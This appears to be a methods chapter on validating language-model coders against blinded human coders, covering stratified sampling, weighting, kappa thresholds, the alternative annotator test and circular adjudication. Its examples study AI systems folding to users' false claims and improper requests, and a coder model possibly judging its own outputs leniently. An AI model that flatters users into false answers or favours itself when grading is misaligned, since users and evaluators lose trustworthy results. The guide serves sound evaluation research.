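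When a code records that something is absent, the coder's oversights inflate the count. Suppose researchers want to know how often A adopts the user's answer without admitting that it has changed its own. A adopts the user's answer in 300 replies and admits the change in 240 of them, but the coder finds only 216 of those admissions. It therefore reports 84 replies without an admission when there are only 60. Checking the quotes won't reveal the 24 errors, because all 216 quotes are genuine and correct. The errors are among the 84 replies that have no quote, so people should read those in full.

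### Missed cases

Ordinary codes have a similar problem. Quotes exist only where the coder marked something, so reading them can reveal false positives but not missed cases. Suppose that 30 of the 300 replies the coder marked for A did not give in, and that the coder missed 50 others that did. The true rate is 32%. A reviewer who reads every quote and removes the 30 false marks will report 27%, which is further from the true rate than the original 30%.

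Another coder could search the unmarked replies for passages that show the behaviour, much as DeepSeek searched the guidelines for better evidence. This might find some of the 50 with little effort, but it would miss any that both coders overlook for the same reason. To estimate how many cases the first coder missed, people have to read a random sample of the replies it left unmarked.

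## Drawing the blinded human subsample

The validation subsample, which people code with the same rubric as the model coder, includes a random sample of the unmarked replies. If people have seen the model coder's labels, they may repeat some of its errors, and comparing the two sets of labels won't reveal those errors. If they expect model A to give in more than model B, their bias becomes part of the standard for judging the model coder. To guard against both problems, the human coders work without seeing the model coder's output and without knowing which model or condition a response came from or what result the researchers expect.

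### What to hide, and how

| What to hide | What may happen if human coders know it |
|---|---|
| The coder's label, quote and explanation | They accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves |
| The subject model's name | They read the same words more harshly from one model than from another |
| The experimental condition | They find the effect that the condition is supposed to have |
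| The hypothesis and any early results | They settle doubtful cases in its favour |
| The other human coders' labels | Their agreement is no longer independent evidence |

The simplest arrangement is for someone who will not code any responses to prepare two files. The coding file gives each response a random number and contains only the text and any context the rubric requires. The key file links each number to the model that wrote the response, the condition and the language model coder's output, and the human coders see it only after handing in their labels. The responses need shuffling, because a person who reads 100 from one model and then 100 from another will notice the change. File names and timestamps can also reveal which model wrote a response.

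Some responses name their own model, as in "I'm Claude, and I'm confident that the capital is Canberra." A program can search for the names of models and developers and replace them with the same placeholder. Someone who isn't a coder should check each replacement, since a response may mention a company for other reasons. The model coder should read the same edited text, because otherwise some of its disagreements with the human coders may come from the editing. When a code concerns what a model claims about its own identity, the names have to stay, and the researchers should report that the blinding was incomplete.

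A person who has read many replies may still recognise model A by its headings and bold type. If the rubric doesn't depend on formatting, the coding file can show every reply as plain text. The researchers can also ask the human coders afterwards to guess which model wrote each reply. With two models and equal numbers of replies, random guesses would be right about 50% of the time, so coders who were right 80% of the time were not really blind to the model.

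Conditions are harder to hide, because the difference between them is often in the user's message. Suppose half the simulated users in the invented study object politely and half angrily. Under the rubric, coders judge only which answer the reply leaves the user with, so the file can omit the objection and show the question, the two candidate answers and the reply. But a reply that begins "I understand your frustration" will still reveal the condition.

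Some codes require context. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) coded 17,930 turns from conversations between a GPT-4o career adviser and participants in a trial. Their code "challenge" applies only when the adviser raises a doubt that the participant had not raised, so their human coders saw each turn with the two turns before it. When the context reveals the condition, researchers can at least keep the hypothesis from the coders.

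### What happens when people see a model's labels

Many projects skip blinding and ask people to review the model's labels, which seems quicker and still leaves the final decision to a person. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 crowdworkers. Most labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using a codebook with 20 labels. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list identified as coming from an AI, or as highlighted options in the form. Another group saw a list of labels from Llama 3.1 70B.

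| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the crowd also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the crowd's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's average F1 score against the crowd's labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's F1 score for "health education and support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Excerpts with the label "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so GPT-4's score on one label rose by 0.56 only because the human labels had changed. The last row shows that the effect could distort the findings as well as the accuracy figures, because a motive that was rare in the unassisted coding became nearly five times as common. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

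Seeing the same suggestions also makes people agree more with one another. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five annotators when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the form highlighted the labels in advance. Two human coders who see the model coder's quotes may therefore agree closely with each other and with the model largely because they saw the quotes.

Reviewing GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The assisted annotators felt more confident, so coders' confidence is not a safeguard against being swayed by the suggestions.

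Schroeder and colleagues chose a subjective task on which crowdworkers agreed only weakly before the experiment. Experts, or people applying a tighter rubric, might resist suggestions better. Some of the movement towards the models' labels may also have corrected people's oversights. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe how annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo labelled thousands of short sentences for cues about the speaker, such as age or diet. Judged against later, revised labels, the annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label but often missed about half of the cases. The comparison set deliberately over-represented disputed sentences, so the usual share of misses was probably lower, but a model had still found some of the cases that people had missed.

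Annotators can use the model's help without giving up blinding if they see its output only after making their own judgements, as in Gao and colleagues' procedure. In a validation subsample, researchers should store these first labels, use them to measure agreement, and record any later ruling on a dispute in a separate column.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes a rubber-stamp effect, in which people trust a model's labels and stop examining them critically. If people have already reviewed a model's labels, researchers can check for this effect by asking others to label a sample from scratch. Researchers can also plant known errors among the model's labels and count how many the reviewers catch.

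Rubber-stamping would distort the results most where the coder treats two models differently. In an earlier example, the coder wrongly marked 100 of A's replies because of their polite openings, which made A's rate 30% when the true rate for both models was 20%. If reviewers saw the labels and accepted half of these mistakes, the researchers would correct A's rate only to 25% and report a five-point gap between models that do not differ.

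### What clinical trials show about expectations

Knowing where a response came from can also bias a person who never sees the coder's label. The best evidence comes from medicine, where trials sometimes have one assessor who knows which treatment each patient received and another who does not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* includes results from three analyses in which Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the two kinds of assessor within the same trials. All three concern subjective outcomes, such as a doctor's impression of whether a patient has improved.

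For yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment here, so if blinded assessors found a modest benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would find 0.51. For the time until an event, the corresponding ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). On rating scales, unblinded assessors rated the treatment's benefit 0.23 standard deviations higher (0.06 to 0.40). *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* also cites work by Hróbjartsson and colleagues in which unblinded assessors over-rated the patients in the treatment group, and explains that investigators who look for a particular response tend to see it even when it is absent.

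Other medical evidence shows little or no effect from blinding. When *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases* pooled four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, blinding the assessors made almost no difference (a ratio of 1.01). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no effect on reported harms, even subjective ones (a ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.11). These analyses compare different trials, which may vary in other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates such comparisons as low-certainty evidence and comparisons within a trial as moderate-certainty evidence. Assessors may also have weaker expectations about side effects than about benefits.

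Judging whether a reply gave in is more like assessing a subjective outcome than reading a blood test. The size of the bias measured in medical trials won't carry over to people reading chat replies, but its cause could. A person who expects model A to give in may read "You may well be right" as giving in when A wrote it and as politeness when model B did. The human labels would then contain differential error, and the language model coder would look wrong where it was right. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias later, whereas hiding the spreadsheet column that shows which model wrote each reply takes a few minutes.

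### Who should code, and how to train them

At least two people should independently code the whole subsample. If only one person does, nobody can separate the coding model's errors from that person's. Gao and colleagues had one main annotator per language and a senior expert who checked some of the labels, and they acknowledge that this limited their ability to calculate agreement between annotators.

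At least one of the human coders should have had no part in writing the rubric or the model's prompt. People who wrote a rule know what they meant by it and may apply it that way even where the wording is unclear. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini coded people's survey answers for signs that the writer had made up their mind about a policy before the study. Two human coders drafted the codebook together, and one of them, Rater A, adapted it into the model's prompt. On 200 answers, the model disagreed with Rater A on 8 (kappa 0.91) and with Rater B on 17 (kappa 0.80). The intervals for the kappas overlap, so part of the difference may be chance. But the model would have looked more accurate if only Rater A had checked it than if only Rater B had, and someone who had no part in drafting the codebook might have disagreed with the model more often still.

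The expertise human coders need depends on the code. In the invented study, anyone who can read carefully can decide which answer a reply leaves the user with, because the file lists both answers. Judging whether a medical reply omits an important warning requires a doctor, since a layperson may not know the warning exists.

Crowdworkers need a check that they have understood the task. Schroeder and colleagues had 15 to 20 people label the same excerpts and chose a few labels on which nearly everyone agreed. They then mixed two of these items into each annotator's batch of 20. Annotators failed 11.6% of the checks, about as often with suggestions as without.

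People learn a rubric by applying it separately to the same responses and then discussing their differences. The two coders in the career-adviser study practised on 40 turns and revised the codebook before they began the real sample. Ashkinaze and colleagues held three practice rounds of 20 answers each. The model had already coded all the answers using a draft prompt, so each round could combine ten random answers with ten that the model had marked as positive. This gave the two people enough positive cases to discuss. After the third round they no longer disagreed about how to apply the codebook, so they froze it.

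None of those 60 practice answers appeared in the validation sample, which must exclude them as well as the pilot responses. Researchers should also train the human coders before freezing the rubric, because discussion often changes a rule. Once coding of the real subsample begins, the coders should not discuss responses until both have finished.

### How many responses

Two people coded 200 of the 17,930 turns in the career-adviser study, or about 1%. Nepal and colleagues defend this by arguing that precision depends on how many items people code, not on their share of the total. Suppose the model coder mislabels 10% of responses. The standard error of the measured error rate is 2.0 percentage points if people check a random 200 out of 2,000 responses, and 2.1 if they check a random 200 out of two million. A rule such as "validate 10% of the data" therefore produces too small a sample in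 a small study and a far larger one than necessary in a large study.

Only responses that contain the behaviour count towards sensitivity. If people find 50 such responses and the coder marked 45 of them, its sensitivity is 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.79 to 0.96. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more cases, and how many randomly drawn responses people must read to find them.

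| Responses with the behaviour | Marked by the coder | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 0.90 | Random responses needed if 30% have it | Random responses needed if 5% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.60–0.98 | 33 | 200 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.79–0.96 | 167 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.83–0.94 | 333 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.85–0.93 | 667 | 4,000 |

A subsample of 200 may be adequate for a common behaviour and nearly useless for a rare one in the same study. In the career-adviser study, the agreement figures for the code "challenge" (a kappa of 0.34 and raw agreement of 93%) imply that the two human coders disagreed on seven of the 100 adviser turns and both applied the code to only about two. Two agreed cases are too few to show how many challenges the model coder missed, yet one of the study's main findings is that the adviser challenged participants in just 1.2% of its turns. Nepal and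 colleagues rechecked that figure in other ways because it surprised them.

### Covering every model and condition

The subsample also has to include responses from every subject model and condition, with separate results for each. In the polite-openings example, a random 200 replies from both models would contain about ten errors, so the coder would appear to be 95% accurate. If the researchers split those replies by model, they would find about ten errors in roughly 100 replies from A and none in roughly 100 from B, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If they had drawn all 200 from B, they would have concluded that the coder was perfect.

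Crayton's 288 responses were too few to establish a difference between prompts, so other cases may need more. Even with 100 responses per model, the interval around the estimated sensitivity is wide, because only 20 or 30 of those responses may contain the behaviour.

If a study has sixty subject models, hand-coding 100 replies from each is too much work. One compromise is to take 10 replies from every model, enough to expose a language-model coder that fails badly on one of them, and to draw the rest of the subsample from the models in the main comparisons. If the main result compares two developers, for example, the researchers can draw several hundred replies from each developer, spread across its models.

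### Rare codes and the need for weights

At two minutes per response, each human coder would need about 33 hours to read 1,000 responses and find 50 cases. Researchers usually reduce this work with a stratified sample. They group the responses by the model coder's label and draw a larger share of the responses it marked as cases than of the rest.

Suppose a language model marks a rare behaviour in 100 of 2,000 responses. Human coders then code all 100 of these and a random 200 of the other 1,900. They find the behaviour in 80 of the marked responses and 4 of the 200 unmarked ones.

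| Coder's label | All responses | Coded by people | Behaviour found | Weight | Estimated total with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Unmarked | 1,900 | 200 | 4 | 9.5 | 38 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 84 | | 118 |

Each unmarked response in the sample stands for 9.5 in the full set, so the four missed cases stand for 38:

$$4 \times \frac{1900}{200} = 38, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{80}{80 + 38} = 0.68$$

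A researcher who forgets the weights will divide 80 by 84 and report a sensitivity of 0.95, which implies that the coder misses one case in twenty. The best estimate is that it misses nearly one in three. The unweighted specificity is too low, at 0.91 (196 of 216 responses without the behaviour) instead of 0.99 (1,862 of 1,882). Researchers can recover the right figures later only if the file records the stratum and weight of every response.

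Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate depends on only four responses. The 95% interval for the share of cases among the unmarked responses runs from about 0.8% to 5%, which means between 15 and 96 missed cases and a sensitivity between 0.46 and 0.84. If people coded 600 unmarked responses and found 12 cases, the sensitivity estimate would still be 0.68, but the interval would narrow to about 0.55 to 0.79. Coders' time is often better spent on more unmarked responses than on checking every marked one.

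A second coder can help choose which responses people should check. Suppose it marks 100 of the 1,900 responses that the first coder left unmarked. People could code all 100 and a random 200 of the remaining 1,800. If they found 30 cases in the first group and one in the second, the estimated number of missed cases would be 39, made up of the 30 from the first group and nine extrapolated from the random group. Most of the estimate would then come from cases that people had read. The random group is still needed to estimate how many cases both coders missed.

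Choosing responses on which a model and people disagree can also make a coder look less accurate than it is. Gao and colleagues drew about twice as many disputed sentences as undisputed ones. On that set, four models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.44 for the label "child". On a fuller set that included the ordinary sentences, scores were above 0.7, although most of that set had the older and less consistent human labels. Gao and colleagues describe the first set as a hard benchmark and warn against treating it as an unbiased sample.

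The strata must stay hidden from the human coders. If coders know that a third of the file is marked responses, they may expect more positives and so code more responses as positive. The researchers should shuffle the strata together and not tell the coders the proportions.

In the invented study, the natural strata are the four combinations of subject model and coder's label. The researchers could draw 100 replies from each. A has 300 marked replies and 700 unmarked ones, so its sampled replies would have weights of 3 and 7, while B's would have weights of 2 and 8. Each person would read all 400 sampled replies in about 13 hours. This sample is large enough to estimate the coder's errors for each model separately, and the later correction of the rates depends on those estimates.

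### Two real designs compared

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four models warn users that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. The models saw the same statistics under an academic prompt, which asked them to examine the causal relationship, and a practical one, which asked for advice a manager could use. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored all 480 responses from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as cautious. The share of cautious responses was 92 to 100% under the academic prompt and 7 to 18% under the practical one.

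Okumura checked these scores with a much simpler human sample than the one in *The As-If Machine*.

| | *The As-If Machine* | Okumura |
|---|---|---|
| What the coder labelled | 1,264 people's survey answers from two experiments | 480 responses from four models under two prompts |
| Human coders | Two, working independently | One, the study's author |
| Coder's labels hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Responses coded by people | 200 | 50 |
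| How the study drew them | 100 at random, and 100 from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers | At random from one model under one prompt |
| Kappa between coder and people | 0.91 and 0.80 overall, 0.71 and 0.66 in the random half | 0.79 |

Both studies hid the coder's labels and reported fairly similar kappas, but the kappas measure different things. Okumura's 50 responses all came from Claude Opus 4.7 under the practical prompt, so his check does not measure the coder's errors on the academic responses or on the other three models. Okumura scored the responses himself, knowing the hypothesis and the model and condition behind each one. He is an expert in econometrics and well qualified to recognise a warning about confounding, but without a second person nobody can tell how much the scores depend on his reading. He acknowledges that the check does not guarantee the scores for all models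 and conditions.

The main result probably holds, because the gap between the two prompts is more than 80 points for every model. Coding errors could produce such a gap only if the coder were wrong about most of the responses in one condition. In the one combination Okumura checked, its scores differed from his on only 5 of 50 responses, never by more than one point. The comparison between models is less secure. Their rates under the practical prompt range from 7% to 18%, and if all five disagreements had crossed the line between 1 and 2 in the same direction, they would have moved one model's rate by ten points. Opus 4.7, which has the highest rate, was also the coder, and human labels on its own responses alone cannot show whether it scored itself more leniently than the others.

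Okumura would have learned more from the same effort by drawing six responses from each of the eight combinations of model and prompt, 48 in all. Six are too few to measure the coder's accuracy in any one combination, but the 24 academic responses would have been enough to show whether the coder was wrong about most of them.

Ashkinaze and colleagues designed their sample for a rare code. The coder applied it to only 10.3% of the answers, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 positives. They therefore drew only half of the sample at random. For the other half, they drew 55 answers that had been marked using the draft prompt and 45 that had not. They shuffled the answers together and also reported the random half separately, because choosing answers by a model's label can inflate agreement with the model.

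Their published counts show how large that inflation can be. Over all 200 answers, the coder found 58 of the 63 cases that Rater A marked and 53 of the 62 that Rater B marked, for sensitivities of 0.92 and 0.85. In the random half, it found 7 of 9 and 8 of 13, or 0.78 and 0.62. These lower figures are very uncertain because they rest on so few cases, but they come from the half that resembles the full data. A weighted estimate from all 200 answers would have been more precise than one from the random half alone, and lower than the unweighted estimate.

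Even this design does not check the comparison between experiments. The model coder found settled attitudes in 13.7% of the answers in an experiment on science funding and 6.5% in one on satellite security. At those rates, the random half of the sample would contain about seven positives from the first experiment and three from the second, too few to show whether the model coder missed more in one than in the other. The answers would often have revealed which experiment they came from, so the human coders could not be fully blind to it. The difference between the two rates is only one of several pieces of evidence for that study's explanation of its results. If it had been the main finding, the sample would have needed to be stratified by experiment as well as by the model coder's label.

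## Reading the agreement between coders and people

Once the people hand in their labels, the researchers open the key file and compare everyone's labels with the coder's. Suppose that in the invented study, after weighting the sampled replies back to the full set, the two people agree with each other at a kappa of 0.78, and the coder agrees with them at 0.74 and 0.71. Whether these figures are good enough depends on the claim the labels have to support.

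### What the usual thresholds can settle

Two scales are commonly used to interpret agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, the content analyst who devised alpha, recommends relying on a variable only if alpha reaches 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs come from a policy he and his colleagues adopted for a 1969 study of television violence. The biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the other scale in 1977, calling a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They described the divisions as arbitrary and used the labels to discuss one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis.

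The scales conflict, since a coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on one and too low for even a tentative conclusion on the other. Neither can show whether a comparison between subject models is sound. In the polite-openings example, 100 wrong marks on A's replies created a ten-point gap between two models that gave in equally often. If people had read all 2,000 replies and labelled them correctly, their agreement with the coder would have been as follows.

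| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Both models together | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The overall kappa is above 0.80 even though the gap between A and B is false. A coder that made more errors but spread them evenly over A and B would have a lower kappa but distort the comparison less.

A coder can also pass a threshold on one set of material and fail it on another. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 against the labels in MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two answers, and 0.875 against those in JudgeBench, which record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa was lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench (0.283 against 0.465), and its rank among the 21 coders fell from fifth to twentieth. A good score on a public benchmark therefore doesn't replace checking the coder on the study's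 own codes.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes coders look more reliable than they are. On MT-Bench it exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every coder. They attribute this gap to kappa's correction for chance, but the correction can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, a drop that would require chance agreement of 69% if the correction were the only cause. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) are about equally common, as the paper describes them, chance agreement is only 33% and kappa would be 0.77. The raw figure also leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. Researchers should calculate all their agreement figures on the same responses, including those that are hard to judge.

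### Starting with the agreement between people

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well the people agree with one another. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reran coding tasks from 14 political-science studies, with three people labelling 100 texts for each. Alpha among the people was 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning and −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric. A model whose alpha with people was 0.45 would be a poor coder of negative campaigning, but the people's labels for emotive rhetoric were too inconsistent to test a model against.

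A coder can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people each mislabel a random 10% of replies, they agree with each other on 82%, while a coder that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on 90%. A coder that only matches the human figure may still be worse than a person, because its errors may all fall on one subject model while people's errors are scattered.

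Readers can't make this comparison if a study reports only its final figure. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to code newspaper headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Two people coded 153 of the headlines without seeing the model's labels. They disagreed about the stance of 67 (kappa 0.48), and a third analyst settled those cases. The model agreed with the settled labels at 0.89. The abstract gives the 0.89 but not the 0.48, so someone who read only the abstract would think stance was easy to code.

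Researchers should also report agreement separately for each code. In Ahmed's study, the model missed about 17% of the headlines that blamed somebody for the outbreak, and one of the main findings is that blame was rare. The finding still holds, because correcting for the misses would raise the count only from 37 of 403 headlines to about 45, but the overall kappa did not show that the coding was weaker for blame. Researchers should also report agreement for each subject model, for the reason shown in the table above. In the invented study, that means separate figures for A and B, both between the people and between each person and the coder.

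Researchers should fix the threshold before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to accept any figure. The rule should state the coefficient, the codes and models it applies to, and what happens to a code that fails. In the invented study, the researchers might decide to report a gap based on the coder's labels alone only if, for A and B separately, the coder's kappa with each person is at most 0.10 below the kappa between the people. The pooled figures of 0.74 and 0.71 would pass against a human figure of 0.78, but the researchers would still need to check each model.

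The rule should also cover changes to the categories. Ahmed's two people agreed at only 0.37 on whether a headline was negative, neutral or positive. Ahmed then merged neutral and positive, and agreement rose to 0.78. The merger was sensible, because most of the disagreements were between those two values. But Ahmed chose it after seeing where the people disagreed, and calculated the 0.78 on the same headlines. Testing the new categories on new headlines would have been fairer.

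### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the fixed threshold with a test of whether the model represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does.

1. At least three people and the coder label the same random sample of replies.
2. The researchers leave one person out. For each reply, they calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the coder, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
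3. The coder earns a point on a reply if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person earns a point if theirs is at least as high as the coder's. If the shares are equal, both earn a point.
4. The researchers average the points over all replies. Call the coder's average $\rho_c$ and the person's $\rho_h$.
5. A paired t-test then checks whether $\rho_c > \rho_h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is how much worse than a person the coder may be, in return for costing less.
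6. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for each person, and correct for having run several tests.
7. The coder passes if it wins against at least half of the people. With three people, that means two.

Suppose three people code 100 replies, and the researchers leave out the first person. The coder and that person match the other two equally well on 90 replies, the coder matches them better on four, and the person matches them better on six. Each one's score is the share of replies on which it does at least as well as the other, so the coder scores 0.94 and the person scores 0.96. With an allowance of 0.1, the coder has to beat 0.86, and the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so it wins. With no allowance, it would lose. A win therefore means the coder is unlikely to be worse than the person by more than the allowance, but it may still be worse.

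The test needs three people because it leaves one out and uses the others as the standard. With only two, the standard would be a single person, and a model that shared that person's habits would win for that reason alone. The invented study has two human coders, so it would have to recruit a third. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for studies with one expert, which compares how closely the model and some non-experts match the expert's labels.

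The allowance was 0.1 when the coder would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. With a smaller allowance, people have to label more responses. The best coders usually passed with fewer than 100 responses at 0.2, but typically needed 100 to 150 at 0.1. On three of the ten datasets, the best coder failed at 0.1 however many responses people labelled. Results also differed between codes on the same material. All the models tested on images of skin lesions passed on features of colour, such as how many colours a lesion had, but did poorly on its symmetry and the shape of its border.

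Passing the test doesn't rule out differential error. In the polite openings example, suppose three people label a random 100 replies from each model without a mistake, while the coder wrongly marks ten of A's. The coder scores 0.95 and each person scores 1.00. With an allowance of 0.1, the coder wins all three comparisons and passes, even though its errors create a false gap between A and B. On A's replies alone, its shortfall is 0.10 and it loses every comparison. The researchers should therefore run the test separately for each subject model. Rare codes also need separate treatment, because a coder that never marked a behaviour found in 5% of replies would still score 0.95 and pass. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified test for such lopsided labels.

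If the people in the test label carelessly, a coder may pass by doing better than they do. That would justify replacing those people, but it is little evidence that the coder is accurate. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to always report agreement among the people and, if it is low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and label more responses.

### Sixty models under pressure

*Conduct Under Pressure* reports nearly all of these figures for one study, including some that count against it. In each scene, a user pushes a model for four turns, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54, or by asking for a doctor's note to cover a sick day they didn't take. The coders record whether the model held its position or folded, and which of 17 "manner" codes describe how, such as "held and warned" or "folded and apologised". The author drafted the codebook after reading 40 conversations, revised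 it once using the coders' disagreements, and froze it. Six model coders, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then coded every conversation. A code counts if at least three of them mark it.

The coders did well at deciding whether a model had held or folded. The author labelled 198 conversations that had supplied no examples for the codebook, and the six coders agreed with these labels at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. With a simpler set of rules written before the codebook, the same coders reached only 0.68 to 0.81, so some of the agreement came from the codebook. But the author, who also wrote the codebook, was the only person to label these conversations.

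For the manner codes, the author and two student assistants separately coded fifty conversations that had not been used for the codebook's examples. Each student had first gone over a worked example with the author for about 45 minutes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 among the three people and 0.66 among the six coders. Both are below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff sets for a tentative conclusion. The coders agreed with one another more than the people did, though the coders may share errors.

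Agreement varied greatly between codes. The next table gives the kappa between the coders' majority (three or more of the six) and each person's original labels.

| Code | Author | First student | Second student | Conversations the coders marked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded and conceded | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Held and offered an alternative | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 18 |
| Held and empathised | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 22 |
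| Held and warned | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 15 |
| Held and cited itself | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Held and explained | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 3 |

The paper set no threshold in advance, which matters because the choice of standard can change whether a code passes. In the table, empathy and warning both pass a threshold of 0.80 when the first student is the standard, but both fail by a wide margin when the author is. Fifty conversations are also too few to tell reliably whether most codes meet a threshold. For example, the first student's 0.83 for empathy has a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.96.

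The results for individual developers show why one person isn't enough to check the coders. One of the paper's main findings is that Anthropic's models tend to name the user's feelings. The coders marked empathy in all ten of the Anthropic conversations, but the author marked it in only three. If the author had been the only person checking, the finding would have looked like a coding error. But each student marked nine of the ten, which suggests the author had missed cases. People can also make errors that favour or penalise one developer. The second student marked "offered an alternative" in all five of Meta's conversations, while the coders and the other two people marked it in none.

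The paper also tested whether models could predict which codes people would apply consistently, since that would make some human coding unnecessary. Three models that had not served as coders ranked the 17 codes by how well two readers would agree on them. Their ranking correlated only 0.28 with the agreement later observed, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few codes. The author also dropped a further revision of the codebook because it made the coders agree more with one another but not with anyone's original labels. Han and Kim found the same pattern when they repaired rubrics automatically.

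### How adjudication can become circular

When coders and people disagree, researchers often want a single reference label for each response, so someone adjudicates. *Conduct Under Pressure* reports that its author compared all three people's labels with the coders' and ruled on the differences using one set of written rules, accepting 113 disputed marks and ruling out 73. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.46 to 0.79, and the author's revised labels agreed with the coders' majority at 0.83.

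Adjudication changed what both figures mean. One person had edited all three sets of labels by the same rules, so the 0.79 largely measures how consistent that person was, as the paper acknowledges. At least three of the six coders had already proposed 112 of the 113 marks the author accepted, so the reference's additions came almost entirely from the labels it was supposed to test.

This would be a problem even if the author had ruled correctly every time. Suppose a person marks 20 of 100 replies as giving in, and the coder marks the same 20 and ten more. Their kappa is 0.74. An adjudicator looks at the ten extra replies and rightly accepts six, which raises kappa to 0.90. The coder has now found all 26 cases in the reference, for a sensitivity of 100%. But suppose another five replies gave in and neither the person nor the coder noticed. The adjudicator sees only disagreements, so these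 five never enter the reference. The coder's true sensitivity is 26 out of 31, or 84%.

The paper offers one piece of evidence that the author's rulings improved the labels. The author adjudicated their own labels before the next person coded the fifty conversations without seeing the coders' marks. On the two codes to which adjudication added most, it raised the author's kappa with that person from 0.33 to 0.83 (empathy) and from 0.26 to 0.80 (warning). This is real support because that person was outside the process. But that person was apparently the first student, who already agreed with the coders at 0.83 and 0.80 on these codes, so moving the author's labels towards the coders' also moved them towards that student's. The second student, who agreed with the coders at only 0.63 and 0.38, would have provided a harder test.

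Adjudication also reversed the result of the alternative annotator test. With an allowance of 0.1 and the people's original labels, four of the six coders passed and won against all three people. With the adjudicated labels, no single coder passed, although the coders' majority vote won against two of the three. The coders' labels were the same both times, but the people agreed with one another much more closely after adjudication, so each was harder to beat.

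Neither result shows whether the coders can replace people. The original labels had an alpha of 0.46, low enough that Calderon and colleagues would ask for a smaller allowance and more conversations. The adjudicated version compared the coders with people whose labels the author had already edited to fit a common standard. The sample of 50 conversations was also smaller than the 100 to 150 that coders typically needed at this allowance, which may explain some of the failures.

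In a further experiment, three models answered neutrally worded versions of the 190 questions the author had ruled on. They agreed with the author 84 to 89% of the time, with or without the written rules. This is weak evidence that models could replace the human adjudicator, because the three models had served as coders and nearly all the accepted marks would also have passed a majority vote of the coders.

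Researchers can avoid most of the circularity by settling disagreements between the people before anyone opens the coder's labels, and storing the result as the reference. If they later review disagreements with the coder, the adjudicator should see both labels without knowing which came from a person. The file should also include some replies on which everyone agreed, especially unmarked ones, because those may include cases that everyone missed. The adjudicator shouldn't be the person who wrote the rubric. Whatever procedure they use, researchers should report the agreement figures from before and after adjudication, as *Conduct Under Pressure* does.

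### Whether people should be the standard

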